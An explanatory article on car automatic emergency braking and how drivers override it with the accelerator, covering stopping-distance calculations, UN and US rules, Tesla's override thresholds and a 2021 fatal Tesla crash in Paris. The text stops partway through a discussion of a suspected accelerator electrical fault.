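# Driver override of automated braking and warnings that return control to the driver

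## How a car warns, brakes and reads the driver's foot

Automatic emergency braking (AEB), called AEBS in United Nations texts, detects an imminent collision and applies the brakes without the driver. Honda sold the first commercial version in Japan in 2003, according to *Progression of Automatic Emergency Braking Technology* (2024), a test report from the American motorists' association AAA, and by 2023 the system came with 89% of new vehicles sold in the United States. A US federal rule requires it on nearly all light vehicles built from September 2029.

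In most of these cars, the driver can override the system (cancel, suspend or outweigh its braking), usually by pressing the accelerator. A driver may do this because the alarm is plainly false, or by mistake when startled, and the software has to respond before anyone can tell which.

### One intervention from start to finish

Most cars monitor the road ahead with a long-range radar and a single camera. AAA found this combination in 69% of US passenger car models in 2023, while Subaru uses two cameras instead. Before the system warns or brakes, its software identifies an object in the car's path and tracks its distance and how fast the gap is closing.

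From those two numbers it estimates the time to collision. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 152* (2020), the international approval rule for AEB in cars and vans, defines this as the distance to the target divided by the relative speed, at any instant:

time to collision = distance ÷ closing speed

A car 30 metres behind a stopped one and closing at 15 metres per second has a time to collision of 2 seconds. The calculation treats both cars' speeds as constant, so it overstates the time left when the car ahead is braking and understates it once the driver's own car begins to slow.

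When the time to collision falls low enough, the car issues a forward collision warning. The US rule, *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, requires a pulsing tone 15 to 30 decibels above the noise in the cabin and a steady red symbol near the driver's line of sight. The stated aim is to make the driver respond immediately. Under the UN text of 2020, if the closing speed is too high for the system to prevent the impact, the warning must come at least 0.8 seconds before emergency braking. If the system could not foresee the collision that early, it must warn the driver at once.

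The car then brakes. The UN text sets the minimum braking demand at a deceleration of 5.0 m/s², roughly half of what good tyres can deliver on a dry road, and many cars brake much harder. Some systems also add force when the driver brakes too gently, which engineers call dynamic brake support.

Lowe and Guvenç (2021), in *A Review of Autonomous Road Vehicle Integrated Approaches*, describe braking as continuing until the car stops or is slow enough that the controller no longer calls for emergency braking. The UN text lets the system release the brakes early if the danger has gone, for instance if the car ahead has driven off. The driver can also end the intervention by steering or using the accelerator.

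The time a driver has between the warning and the braking varies greatly from car to car. AAA drove three 2024 models at a stationary dummy car. Snyder, Forkenbrock and colleagues (2025) ran similar tests on three slightly older cars for NHTSA, the US road safety agency, and reported them in *Assessing the Effect of Test Target Offset on Forward Collision Warning*. The figures below are for a target straight ahead.

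| Car | Test speed | Time to collision at warning | Time to collision at braking | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeep Grand Cherokee, 2024 | 56 km/h | 1.9 s | 1.2 s | AAA |
| Nissan Rogue, 2024 | 56 km/h | 1.9 s | 1.8 s | AAA |
| Subaru Outback, 2024 | 56 km/h | 3.2 s | 1.9 s | AAA |
| Mercedes E300, 2017 | 40 km/h | 2.3 s | 1.0–1.1 s | Snyder and colleagues |
| Nissan Leaf, 2018 | 40 km/h | 2.0–2.1 s | 1.8–1.9 s | Snyder and colleagues |
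| Volvo S90, 2017 | 40 km/h | 2.5–2.6 s | 1.1–1.2 s | Snyder and colleagues |

The Subaru warns its driver more than a second before it brakes. The Rogue warns and brakes at almost the same time, so by the time its driver uses the pedals, the car is already slowing hard.

### A stopped car at 50 km/h

If a car is travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second) toward a stationary car, a warning at a time to collision of 2.0 seconds sounds when the gap is 27.8 metres. That time is near the late end of the range in the table.

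Suppose also that the driver needs one second to get a foot onto the brake, the delay that the US standard uses in its tests with manual braking. In that second the car covers 13.9 metres, half the gap. The distance it then needs to stop is the square of its speed divided by twice its deceleration. The Australian Government's *Australian Design Rule 98/02* (2026), a consultation draft that reprints the UN regulation in its amended form, describes a good dry road as one that permits an average of at least 9 m/s² (or the car's own maximum, if that is lower). At that rate:

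stopping distance = 13.9² ÷ (2 × 9) ≈ 10.7 metres

The driver stops about 3 metres short. A driver who took a quarter of a second longer would hit the car ahead.

Now let the driver do nothing and leave the stop to AEB, starting at a time to collision of 1.1 seconds, as on several of the cars above. The gap is 15.3 metres. At 9 m/s² the car stops with 4.6 metres to spare. At the UN minimum of 5 m/s² it would need 19.3 metres and would strike the target at about 23 km/h, which is just inside what the 2020 text tolerates: up to 25 km/h from a starting speed of 50. (All of this treats the brakes as instantaneous. Real ones take a moment to build pressure, so real margins are thinner.)

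In this example automatic braking starts 0.9 seconds after the warning, and the driver's foot reaches a pedal at 1.0 seconds. The driver's first deliberate movement therefore coincides with the jolt of the car's own braking. At 50 km/h the car covers the spare 4.6 metres in a third of a second. If pressing the accelerator suspends the braking for longer than that, even without adding speed, full braking afterwards comes too late to prevent the impact. A system that suspends braking for half a second to work out what the driver meant therefore can't stop the car in time.

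Slippery roads affect stopping distance more than any refinement of the software could. Lowe and Guvenç give friction values of 0.7 to 0.8 for wet asphalt and 0.2 to 0.3 for packed snow. In the middle of the snow range, the car needs around 39 metres to stop, so a warning at 27.8 metres is too late for either the driver or the automatic braking to stop it in time.

Track tests also suggest that automatic braking works well within limits. AAA's three 2024 models stopped in time in all 45 runs at speeds up to 56 km/h, compared with 23 of 45 for the 2017 and 2018 versions of the same models. None of the three cars that reached the 89 km/h tests stopped in time, and the test driver had to swerve in several runs. *Automatic Emergency Braking*, by Anctil, Charlebois and colleagues, reports Transport Canada tests of a much broader sample, from model years 2013 to 2022. Only 37% of those cars stayed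 within the UN limits in every run toward a stopped target, though many of them predate those limits.

AAA told its test drivers to release the accelerator as soon as the warning appeared. Snyder and colleagues describe the same practice, and the US standard requires a full release within half a second unless cruise control is on. The success rates therefore apply only when drivers take their foot off the accelerator, and don't show what happens when they keep it down or press harder.

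### AEB, adaptive cruise control and Level 2

Drivers easily confuse AEB with two other systems that brake without the driver. Adaptive cruise control is a comfort system that holds a set speed and keeps a gap to the car ahead. Level 2 driver assistance adds automatic steering to that speed control. The level numbers come from the engineering body SAE's scale of driving automation, on which AEB alone is Level 0 and adaptive cruise control alone is Level 1.

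| System | What it controls | When it acts | What the driver must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEB | The brakes | In the last seconds before a predicted collision | Drive the car as if the system were absent |
| Adaptive cruise control | Engine or motor, and brakes | Continuously, once the driver switches it on | Steer, watch the road, and brake when the system slows too little |
| Level 2 driver assistance | Engine or motor, brakes and steering | Continuously, once the driver switches it on | Supervise at all times and step in without being asked |

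From Level 3 upward the car may drive without constant supervision, and it issues a takeover request when it needs the driver back.

Snyder and colleagues measured the difference in braking by driving the same cars at all three levels. When the car ahead braked from 40 km/h, the Mercedes on AEB alone reached firm braking at a time to collision of 1.0 seconds. With adaptive cruise control on, it reached firm braking at about 2.5 seconds and slowed gradually. The cruise control usually slowed the car so early that no collision warning sounded, and the US standard does not require the warning while adaptive cruise control is engaged.

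Cruise control usually slows the car before automatic emergency braking (AEB) is needed, but not reliably. In 8 of 18 runs at 40 km/h toward a stopped target, some with the target half a car's width to one side, the Volvo's cruise control failed to slow the car, and AEB had to stop it late and abruptly. A driver used to cruise control's gentle braking can therefore encounter AEB's violent braking with no practice at it.

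The position of the driver's foot also depends on the system in use. With AEB alone, the foot is often on the accelerator when the warning sounds, because the driver is controlling the speed. With adaptive cruise control or Level 2, it normally rests on the floor, so any press is a new movement. A press is harder to interpret in electric cars with regenerative braking, in which the motor slows the car when the driver eases off the accelerator. The Leaf in the NHTSA tests has a milder and a stronger setting for this braking, and automatically weakens it when the battery is full. In such a car, the driver holds the pedal partly down to keep rolling, so a slightly deeper press may mean only that the driver wants to slow down less.

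### Four meanings of one press

The car can measure only the pedal's position, from 0% (released) to 100% (fully pressed), and how quickly it changes. At least four states of mind in the driver can produce the same reading.

A driver who is pressing the accelerator while the car brakes automatically may have seen that it is braking for a shadow or a metal plate in the road. There may really be a car ahead, and the driver may want to speed up to pull out around it. The driver may also have mistaken the accelerator for the brake. Or the press may be unintentional, because the foot never moved after the warning or the sudden deceleration threw it forward.

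The introduction to UN Regulation 152 allows the driver to override automated braking through a "conscious action", such as a kick-down, which is a fast, full press of the accelerator. The 2020 text also accepts any positive action that indicates the driver is aware of the emergency. This sensibly keeps a resting foot or a small correction from overriding the braking, but it does much less against pedal error, in which a driver who means to brake presses the accelerator instead. Someone who thinks they are making an emergency stop will press the pedal fast and to the floor, and the more urgent the danger, the more this resembles a deliberate kick-down.

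Recordings of ordinary driving show that it is hard to tell what a driver intends from the pedal trace alone. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) averages what drivers did around the moment they intervened against a driver assistance system. Braking came as a short, sharp pulse and steering lasted for several seconds, and both were fairly easy to interpret. Accelerator input rose gradually afterwards, either because drivers were getting back up to speed or because they were still overriding the system; the study does not determine which. These were mostly not emergencies, and averages hide individual cases, but the analysts had the whole recording, whereas a car in mid-intervention has only the part up to that instant.

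### Real or false danger, deliberate or mistaken press

Whether the car should obey the accelerator depends on whether the danger is real and whether the driver meant to press the pedal. Here, a "mistaken" press is any press not made in order to keep going, including pressing the wrong pedal, jerking the leg when startled and resting a foot on the accelerator.

| | Deliberate press | Mistaken press |
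|---|---|---|
| **Real danger** | The driver has judged the situation and may be right (there is room to steer around) or wrong (they have not seen the obstacle). Obeying stakes the outcome on that judgement. | Obeying cancels braking that was needed and may add speed. Refusing can prevent the crash or soften it. |
| **False danger** | The driver is correcting the machine. Obeying ends pointless braking; refusing leaves the car slowing in traffic, with a risk from behind. | Obeying ends the pointless braking, but the car may surge when the driver expected it to slow. Refusing keeps it braking for nothing. |

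A driver can press the accelerator deliberately and still be wrong. A driver looking at a phone may feel the car brake, assume it is another false alarm, and deliberately accelerate into a stopped lorry. Even with good evidence that the press was deliberate, the car would still need good evidence about the road to tell whether the driver was right.

Both sets of rules address false activation, which is automatic braking when there is no real danger of collision. The US standard includes a test in which the car drives over a steel plate like those used to cover roadworks, and the system must add less than 0.25 g to the driver's own braking. The UN text directs manufacturers to avoid automatic braking where the driver would not recognise an impending collision, and its introduction warns against false braking so frequent that drivers switch the system off.

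Real activations are hard to tell from false ones even when engineers have time to analyse them afterwards. *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle* (Betschinske and Peters, 2025) considers how engineers can replay recorded drives through AEB software and determine whether each braking command was justified. In a simulation, they could run the scene again without the intervention and see whether the cars collide. They cannot do this with a recording, whose measurements are uncertain and which already includes the driver's own reaction. A driver who braked or swerved in time prevented the collision that would have shown the braking command was justified. Companies often rely on people to watch the scene and label it by judgement, which Betschinske and Peters regard as a source of bias.

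## What rules and software do when the driver presses the accelerator

In much of the world, drivers have the right to stop automatic braking under two paragraphs of UN Regulation 152, which India has copied and Australia proposes to copy. Neither paragraph gives a numerical pedal position, so each manufacturer chooses its own. Tesla's positions are known because French accident investigators asked for them.

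### The override clause in UN Regulation 152

Paragraph 5.3.1 requires the manufacturer to give the driver a way to interrupt both the collision warning and the emergency braking. Under paragraph 5.3.2, the driver may do this by any "positive action" that "indicates that the driver is aware of the emergency situation". Its two examples are a kick-down and operating the direction indicator. The manufacturer must give the technical service (the laboratory that tests the car for approval) a list of the actions its cars accept, which becomes an annex to the test report.

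Sources cite the override clause as either paragraph 5.2 or 5.3. The correct number is 5.3, both in the United Nations text of 2020 and in the current 02 series of amendments, which the Australian Government reprints up to its fifth supplement, of January 2026. The confusion may have started because paragraph 5.2, which sets out how well the system must brake, refers the reader to 5.3.2 for the driver's role. The clause's wording is identical in both versions. The amendments up to 2021 had other aims, which GlobalAutoRegs, a database of vehicle regulations, lists as tougher pedestrian tests, new bicycle tests and better checks against false reactions.

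Two changes elsewhere in the regulation affect driver override. The 2020 text required a certain braking performance "when the system is activated", but the current text requires it only when there is no driver input that would interrupt the braking. A car therefore complies even if it hits the target at full speed because its driver pressed the accelerator.

The other change concerns false activation. The 2020 rule depended on whether the driver would recognise the danger. The current text instead requires manufacturers to avoid automatic braking where there is no risk of an imminent collision, so it accepts braking for a danger the driver has missed. That is reasonable for a safety system, but some drivers will feel the car brake for no reason they can see, and they are likely to press the accelerator.

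Regulation 152 does not require an *accelerator* override. It requires some means of interruption, and the kick-down is an example. As the clause is worded, a manufacturer could list steering and the indicator, leave the pedal out, and still comply. (Whether the UN should go further and remove the pedal from the examples is a separate dispute.)

The term "kick-down" comes from cars with automatic gearboxes, where it makes the gearbox shift to a lower gear for overtaking. The French investigators paraphrase the UN wording as *en rétrogradant*, "by changing down". An electric car with a single fixed gear has no lower gear, so its manufacturer has to decide how far the driver must press the accelerator for it to count as a kick-down.

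The condition about awareness is harder to apply than it looks. A driver who stamps on the accelerator instead of the brake usually does so because they know there is an emergency, while a driver overriding a false activation sees no emergency. Read literally, the clause therefore fits the first driver better than the second. The system needs to detect whether the driver intends to keep going, and awareness of an emergency is a poor indicator of that.

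The regulation also doesn't require the manufacturer's choices to be tested on the track. Its tests cover stationary cars, moving cars, pedestrians, bicycles, electrical failures and the off switch, and none involves a driver trying to interrupt the braking. The laboratory receives the list of positive actions, but the clause sets no standard for rejecting any of them.

The rules for an off switch are much stricter than those for interrupting the braking. If a car has an off switch, using it must take at least two deliberate actions, and it must not work above 10 km/h. A warning light must stay on while AEB is off, and AEB must turn back on the next time the car starts. The driver can interrupt emergency braking with one action at any speed. This difference has some logic, because switching AEB off removes protection for a whole journey while an interruption affects a single event, though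 it is an event in which the system has predicted a crash.

### Lorries, India, Australia and the United States

The phrase "positive action" is older than Regulation 152. It appears with the same two examples in *Commission Regulation (EU) No 347/2012* (2012), which covers lorries and buses. Under that regulation, manufacturers may let the driver interrupt the warning, but they must let the driver interrupt the emergency braking. If the system warns the driver by braking briefly, the driver must be able to interrupt that too. The approval certificate lists the positive actions for each phase separately, so a manufacturer can accept a light touch to silence the warning and require a firmer one to release the brakes. In the version that Britain retained, the rule has applied to new types of vehicle since November 2016 and to all new vehicles since November 2018.

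India's standard AIS-185, the Automotive Industry Standards Committee's *Approval of vehicles with regard to the Advanced Emergency Braking System* (2025), copies the UN clause almost word for word but numbers it 5.1.1 and 5.1.2. It is based on the original series of Regulation 152, not the current one, and reserves an empty chapter for bicycles. The Australian draft keeps the clause at 5.3 and changes only the recipient of the manufacturer's list, to a "Testing Facility".

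The American standard, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127), is the outlier because it contains no provision on accelerator override, as published in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal rules. Read strictly, the standard could rule out an override, since it requires the car to apply the brakes when a collision is imminent, at any speed between 10 and 145 km/h, and makes no exception for a pressed accelerator. It also forbids manufacturers to provide a control that puts AEB into a noncompliant mode, with exceptions for police vehicles, towing, low-range four-wheel drive and other vehicle systems that interfere with AEB.

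The ban reads more naturally as a ban on off switches, though someone could argue that it covers a pedal override too. It concerns modes, the next clause requires a return to the default mode at each new ignition cycle, and pressing the accelerator for one second doesn't select a mode. The question may never come up in practice, because no test in the standard has the driver press the accelerator after the warning.

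| Rule | Vehicles | Must the driver be able to interrupt the braking? | Status of the accelerator | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 152, 02 series | Cars and vans | Yes | Kick-down is an example | Binding where a country adopts it; since May 2026 countries may refuse most approvals to the 2020 version |
| EU 347/2012, British version | Lorries and buses | Yes | Kick-down is an example | November 2016 (new types), November 2018 (all new vehicles) |
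| AIS-185, India | Cars and vans | Yes | Kick-down is an example | Published September 2025 |
| Design Rule 98/02, Australia (draft) | Cars and vans | Yes | Kick-down is an example | November 2027 (new models), November 2028 (all) |
| FMVSS 127, United States | Light vehicles up to 4,536 kg | No provision | No provision | September 2029; the regulator has proposed September 2031 |

CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reported that on 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed giving large manufacturers until 1 September 2031 to meet the US automatic emergency braking standard, despite objections from safety advocates who called the delay unnecessary. Small manufacturers would have until September 2032. FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years* and Land Line's *NHTSA* treat the extension as settled, but it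 is only a proposal. Nelson Mullins' *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, a law firm analysis written before the notice came out, points out that the 2029 deadline stands unless the agency adopts a change, and that a court challenge to the whole standard is on hold.

Land Line quotes NHTSA's concern that manufacturers might be unable to certify their cars in time and so be barred from selling them. FenderBender lists changes to the dates, test speeds and malfunction detection. The standard gives American manufacturers no guidance on what the accelerator should do during AEB, and they can expect none from these amendments.

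### Where the test driver's foot is

In the American tests, the driver lifts off the accelerator after the warning. In India's tests, the driver may not adjust any control from four seconds before the predicted collision, except to make slight steering corrections. A driver who has been holding the speed with the accelerator must therefore keep the pedal where it is. The car must brake even though the pedal is partly pressed, and a system that treated a motionless foot as an override would fail. The current UN text keeps this rule for its bicycle test. In its tests with cars and pedestrians, it requires the driver to hold the test speed only until the system intervenes and gives no instruction for the pedal after that.

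So a pass in India shows that the car brakes for a driver who freezes, provided the test driver was not using cruise control. A pass in America does not show this, and neither test covers a driver who presses the accelerator harder.

The American tests for false activation have the same gap. In one, the car drives at 80 km/h between two parked cars standing 4.5 metres apart and must not brake appreciably. If a warning sounds, the driver again releases the accelerator. The test measures whether the car brakes needlessly but not whether the driver could stop that braking, which is the main purpose of an override.

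### Tesla's thresholds as a rule

Tesla's numbers are in section 3.3.3.7 of *Rapport d'enquête technique sur l'accident d'un véhicule électrique* (2024), a report on a fatal crash in Paris by BEA-TT, the French land transport accident bureau. The car was a Model 3 built in July 2021. Tesla updates its software remotely, so newer cars may use different numbers.

Written out as a procedure, the conditions are these:

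1. When AEB starts to brake, store the accelerator position and the steering wheel angle at that moment.
2. If the accelerator goes beyond 90%, stop the automatic braking.
3. If the accelerator rises more than 50% above its stored position, stop the automatic braking.
4. If the steering wheel turns faster than 200 degrees per second, or moves more than 50 degrees from its stored angle, stop the automatic braking.
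5. If the driver releases the brake pedal half a second or more after AEB started, stop the automatic braking.
6. Otherwise keep braking until the system itself ends the intervention.

Step 3 is ambiguous. The French phrase, *plus de 50 % par rapport à la valeur au moment de l'activation*, could mean an increase of 50 percentage points, so that a pedal at 20% has to reach 70%, or an increase of half the stored value, so that it has to reach only 30%. Percentage points are much more likely. If the increase were proportional, a driver whose foot was off the pedal when AEB started would cancel the braking with the slightest touch, because 1.5 times zero is zero. The steering condition in step 4 also supports percentage points, because it adds a fixed amount to the stored value.

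On the percentage-point reading, steps 2 and 3 combine into a single threshold:

braking stops when pedal position > the smaller of 90% and (position at activation + 50 points)

In the first of three hypothetical cases, a driver is cruising with the accelerator pedal at 25% when AEB brakes for a real obstacle, and the jolt throws the driver's foot forward, pushing the pedal to 45% for an instant. In the second, the driver has the pedal at 30% when the car brakes for a shadow, and calmly presses it to 70% to get going again. In the third, the driver lifts off at the warning, so the pedal is at 0%, then means to brake but presses the accelerator to the floor in a fifth of a second.

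| Driver | Pedal at activation | Highest position | Threshold (percentage points) | Result | Threshold if proportional | Result if proportional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foot thrown forward | 25% | 45% | 75% | Keeps braking | 37.5% | Braking stops |
| Calm correction of a false alarm | 30% | 70% | 80% | Keeps braking | 45% | Braking stops |
| Wrong pedal | 0% | 100% | 50% | Braking stops | Just above 0% | Braking stops |

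The rule works well for the first driver. It blocks the second driver, who is right to override, until the pedal passes 80%. It allows the third driver, who is wrong to override, to do so about a tenth of a second into the press, when the pedal is only halfway down. No choice of numbers would fix this. A higher threshold would block more of the calm, deliberate presses and still allow the panicked one, because it goes to the floor.

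The threshold is also lowest for a driver who reacts properly to the warning by lifting off the accelerator. This sets the stored position to zero, and pressing the pedal through half its travel then cancels the braking. BEA-TT put the full travel of this accelerator at about 13 degrees of rotation, so half is roughly 6.5 degrees. A driver who ignored the warning and kept the pedal at 40% or more would have to press it past 90%.

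Tesla's steering condition includes a speed, 200 degrees per second, but its accelerator conditions do not. Under these conditions, a slow press to 91% cancels the braking just as a sudden one does, so Tesla's version of a kick-down depends only on how far the driver presses the pedal. None of the listed conditions depends on whether the obstacle is still ahead.

### Four responses to a press

A car that is braking automatically can respond to the accelerator in four basic ways. It can cancel the braking for good, suspend it until the driver releases the pedal, or ignore the pedal and keep braking. It can also limit the motor's power, so that pressing the pedal produces little or no acceleration whether or not the car keeps braking.

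One car can use more than one of these responses. A Tesla ignores the accelerator below the thresholds and cancels automatic braking above them. In the third trace, the car switches from one response to the other within a tenth of a second.

Ignoring the pedal properly also requires limiting the motor, at least in a powerful car. BEA-TT gives the Model 3's maximum torque as 3,000 newton metres (a figure that makes sense only at the wheels, after gearing) and its maximum laden mass as 2,139 kg. With a wheel radius of about 0.33 metres:

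acceleration = 3,000 ÷ 0.33 ÷ 2,139 ≈ 4.2 m/s²

If the brakes supplied only the UN minimum deceleration of 5 m/s² while the motor pushed against them at full torque, the car would slow at less than 1 m/s². At low speeds this motor delivers full torque from a pedal position of about 80%, so a driver who crosses the 90% threshold is already requesting full torque. If the system then cancels the braking, the car goes from an emergency stop to full acceleration.

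The earlier example of a car approaching a stationary one at 50 km/h shows how much the choice matters. AEB again starts at a time to collision of 1.1 seconds and brakes at 9 m/s². In this case, the driver stamps on the accelerator 0.3 seconds after braking starts, lifts off half a second later, and never touches the brake. Where the motor responds to the pedal, it adds 4 m/s² of acceleration. As before, the calculation assumes that the brakes and motor act instantly and that the car coasts when neither is acting.

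| Response to the press | What the car does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the pedal, motor cut | Brakes throughout | Stops with 4.6 metres to spare |
| Suspend and resume | Accelerates for half a second, then brakes fully again | Hits at about 31 km/h |
| Limit the motor, brakes released | Coasts from the moment of the press | Hits at about 40 km/h |
| Cancel | Accelerates for half a second, then coasts | Hits at about 47 km/h |

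If the system cancels braking, a half-second mistake undoes nearly all of the braking's effect. If the driver's foot stayed down, the car would arrive at about 53 km/h, faster than it was going when the system intervened. Suspending the braking and then resuming it recovers some of the loss, but only because this driver lets go quickly. Limiting the motor helps little here if the brakes come off at the same time. It helps more from a standstill or at parking speeds, where nearly all of the danger comes from the motor. The UN wrote Regulation 175 on pedal error for those conditions.

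The ranking reverses when the automatic braking is a false activation, because a car that ignores the accelerator then stops in a live lane even though the driver is pressing it. Land Line describes an open NHTSA investigation of Freightliner trucks, with 18 complaints of automatic braking without an obstacle. In some cases the truck came to a complete halt in its lane. A driver with a lorry close behind has good reason to want the car to obey the accelerator at once.

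### Cruise control and Level 2

Pressing the accelerator is a normal part of driving with adaptive cruise control on. On the Model 3 that BEA-TT examined, pressing the pedal suspends cruise control and lets the driver exceed the set speed. When the driver lets go, cruise control resumes and returns the car to the stored speed. The driver can do this many times in a journey without switching the system off.

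The brake pedal switches cruise control off altogether. The two systems thus assign nearly opposite meanings to the pedals:

| Driver's action | AEB (braking in progress) | Adaptive cruise control | Cruise control with automatic steering (Level 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator | Ignored below the thresholds, cancels the braking above them | Exceeds the set speed; control resumes on release | Exceeds the set speed; not a listed way of ending the steering |
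| Brake | Releasing it after half a second or more cancels the braking | Switches the system off | Switches both off |
| Steering wheel | A fast or large turn cancels the braking | Not a listed way of ending it | Ends the automatic steering |

*Responses of a 2021 Tesla Model 3, from BEA-TT.*

AEB is separate from cruise control and can still brake such a car for an obstacle while the driver holds the accelerator down. One of its cancelling conditions compares the pedal's current position with its position at activation, which would make little sense if AEB could not start with the pedal pressed. But if the pedal is already beyond 90%, then on a literal reading of the thresholds, it meets the condition for cancelling the moment braking would begin. Cruise control resumes when the driver releases the pedal, so until then the driver should not count on its early, gradual braking.

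A driver who overrides cruise control with the accelerator is therefore left with AEB's late, hard braking, without the early slowing that usually makes it unnecessary. The change may be harder to notice with Level 2 systems. Pressing the accelerator does not end Tesla's automatic steering, so the wheel can keep moving by itself while the driver controls the speed. A driver could easily take the moving wheel as a sign that the car is still managing the gap ahead.

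Cruise control also affects AEB's thresholds indirectly, because the pedal does not move when cruise control accelerates a Tesla. A driver whose foot is off the pedal has a stored position of 0%, and if the same thresholds apply with cruise control on, a press to just over 50% cancels emergency braking. A driver controlling the speed by foot has to press further, despite being more involved in controlling it. Above 30 km/h, this car slows down by itself whenever the pedal is below about 20%, so holding a steady speed takes at least that much, and cancelling takes a press beyond about 70%.

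Regulation 152 lets manufacturers suspend AEB or change how it brakes while an automated driving function is controlling the car's speed, provided that the car remains at least as good at avoiding collisions as AEB would be in manual driving. One such function is the automated lane keeping that some countries allow at Level 3. FMVSS 127 lets NHTSA test with cruise control in any available setting, so AEB has to pass with cruise control on. Neither set of tests includes a driver pressing the accelerator while cruise control is on.

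## Crash investigations in which the driver pressed the accelerator

On a Paris street in 2021, a Tesla braked automatically for 0.29 seconds before the driver cancelled the braking by pressing the accelerator, almost certainly without knowing that it had begun. The car then accelerated out of his control. Tesla's thresholds became public because of this braking event.

### The avenue d'Ivry, second by second

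On the evening of 11 December 2021, a 57-year-old off-duty taxi driver was taking his family to dinner in a Tesla Model 3 along the avenue d'Ivry. The street had a 30 km/h limit and a single traffic lane, separated from a cycle path by concrete blocks. The Tesla was his first fully electric car, and he had driven it about 20,000 km in four months. He was driving manually, with cruise control and automatic steering off. About halfway along the street, the car braked sharply, then accelerated for about 20 seconds. It killed a cyclist and injured around twenty people at the junction where it stopped.

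BEA-TT reconstructed the sequence of events from a log the car had sent to Tesla, footage from the car's own cameras and a police surveillance camera, and the event data recorder, which stores speed, pedal and braking data from the seconds before a crash. The log's clock runs an hour behind Paris time.

| Log time | Seconds since braking began | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 19:42:43.582 | −0.56 | Accelerator at 28.8%, speed about 18 km/h |
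| 19:42:44.139 | 0 | AEB starts braking; the car issues its only collision warning |
| 19:42:44.295 | 0.16 | Brake pressure reaches 48.9 bar |
| 19:42:44.430 | 0.29 | AEB ends; speed bottoms out at 8.5 km/h at about this point |
| 19:42:44.591 | 0.45 | Accelerator at 95.6% |
| 19:42:45.602 | 1.46 | Accelerator at 100% |
| About 19:42:49 | About 5 | The driver swerves toward plastic bollards at 60 km/h |
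| About 19:42:56 | About 12 | The car hits the cyclist from behind at 118 km/h |
| 19:43:05.635 | 21.5 | The car hits street furniture at about 140 km/h |

The log does not record that the accelerator cancelled the braking, so the investigators inferred it by elimination. Below 50 km/h, Tesla's AEB brakes until the car stops unless the driver cancels it. This car never stopped, so the driver must have cancelled the braking. The steering wheel had turned about 31 degrees, well short of the 50 degrees Tesla requires for steering to cancel it. Releasing the brake pedal cancels braking only from half a second after it begins, and the braking had ended by then. The only remaining explanation was the accelerator, and its next logged position was above the 90% threshold.

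BEA-TT gives a plausible explanation for why the driver pressed the accelerator. He had just eased off it to slow for two pedestrians standing on the right, using regenerative braking as he had all along the street, and then pressed it again to pass them. With the pedal at 28.8%, the motor should have been delivering about 1,200 newton metres, close to half its maximum, but the car slowed abruptly. With no obstacle in view, he probably thought regenerative braking was still active and pressed harder to keep the car from stopping.

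The driver could hardly have misread the braking and decided to press the accelerator harder before AEB ended. BEA-TT estimates that a driver needs about a second to detect something, identify it, decide and act, but AEB ended 0.29 seconds after it started and only 0.14 seconds after the brake pressure peaked. BEA-TT uses the same argument to rule out the brake pedal, because the driver could hardly have moved his foot across to it in so short a time.

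More likely, his foot was already going down when the braking began. In the preceding seconds, the car had only held its speed with the pedal at 25% to 30%, although it should have been accelerating, which would have given him a reason to press further. Or the deceleration may have thrown his foot forward. In either case, the mistaken idea about regenerative braking could explain why he kept the pedal down, but it poorly explains the first movement of his foot, which cancelled the braking.

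### A warning that one passenger heard

The warning began at the same time as the braking, which UN Regulation 152 allows when a danger is detected late. The driver cancelled both by pressing the accelerator, so the warning sound can't have lasted much longer than 0.3 seconds.

The driver's stepdaughter, in the back seat, remembered a short sound like a phone receiving a message. Nobody else in the car reported hearing it, and none of the four reported seeing the symbol that the car displays during an AEB intervention. The driver remembered an odd motor noise that he had never heard before, which BEA-TT takes to be the motor spinning up to full power.

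In the Paris crash, the driver failed to notice the intervention. There was no loud alarm, so the crash provides no evidence about drivers startled by one. He panicked several seconds later, in response to the acceleration.

The driver's memory is weak evidence of whether he heard the warning. He thought the runaway had lasted two to three minutes, and he did not remember hitting the cyclist. He could have heard the warning and forgotten it. But it sounded for only a third of a second, with a hard jolt in the middle, so there was very little for him to notice.

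### Why investigators judged the braking false

Video from the car shows no object that it was about to hit. The pedestrians were level with its front end, outside the view of the forward camera, the right-hand camera and the radar. The nearest car ahead was about 15 metres away and moving. Even if it had been stationary, the time to collision at 19 km/h would have been almost 3 seconds. The six cars in the track tests described earlier braked only when the time to collision had fallen to between 1.0 and 1.9 seconds. The concrete blocks lined the street from its beginning and had not triggered AEB.

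BEA-TT never found out what the system had reacted to. It lists conditions that make detection harder: reflections from the road surface, the many light sources of a city at night, a narrow street with parked cars and people close by, and concrete blocks covered in a reflective material known to distort radar signals. The lane was 4 metres wide, narrower than the 4.5-metre gap between two parked cars that a car drives through in the UN test for false reactions that applied when Tesla had this model approved.

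The steering data leave some doubt about the cause of the false activation. The steering wheel went from 6 degrees left before the braking to 25 degrees right during it, toward the side where the pedestrians and parked cars were. If the software predicts the car's path from the steering angle, this movement could briefly have put something solid in the predicted path. BEA-TT doesn't consider this possibility. The activation would still have been false, since the driver was only steering along the street and the braking was unnecessary. But the cause would have been a misjudged path, rather than the detection of an object that wasn't there, as the investigators' list suggests.

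### The case against a technical fault

The driver said that the car had accelerated by itself, and that when he pressed the brake with both feet, the pedal felt hard and wouldn't go down. Many Tesla drivers have said similar things after crashes. NHTSA examined just over 200 such cases and found the accelerator at 85% or more in 97% of the crashes it reviewed. It closed the matter in 2021 without identifying a defect, but reopened the question in June 2023 after receiving a paper that proposed an electrical cause.

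Two sensors on the accelerator produce voltages, and a converter turns them into the number that the car uses as the pedal position. In the proposed fault, the converter's supply voltage drops when the electric power steering draws a heavy current, as it may in a low-speed turn. The converter then multiplies its readings, and the car applies full power in response to a light press. The sensors produce a small voltage even when the pedal is at rest, so in theory the car could accelerate with nobody touching the pedal.

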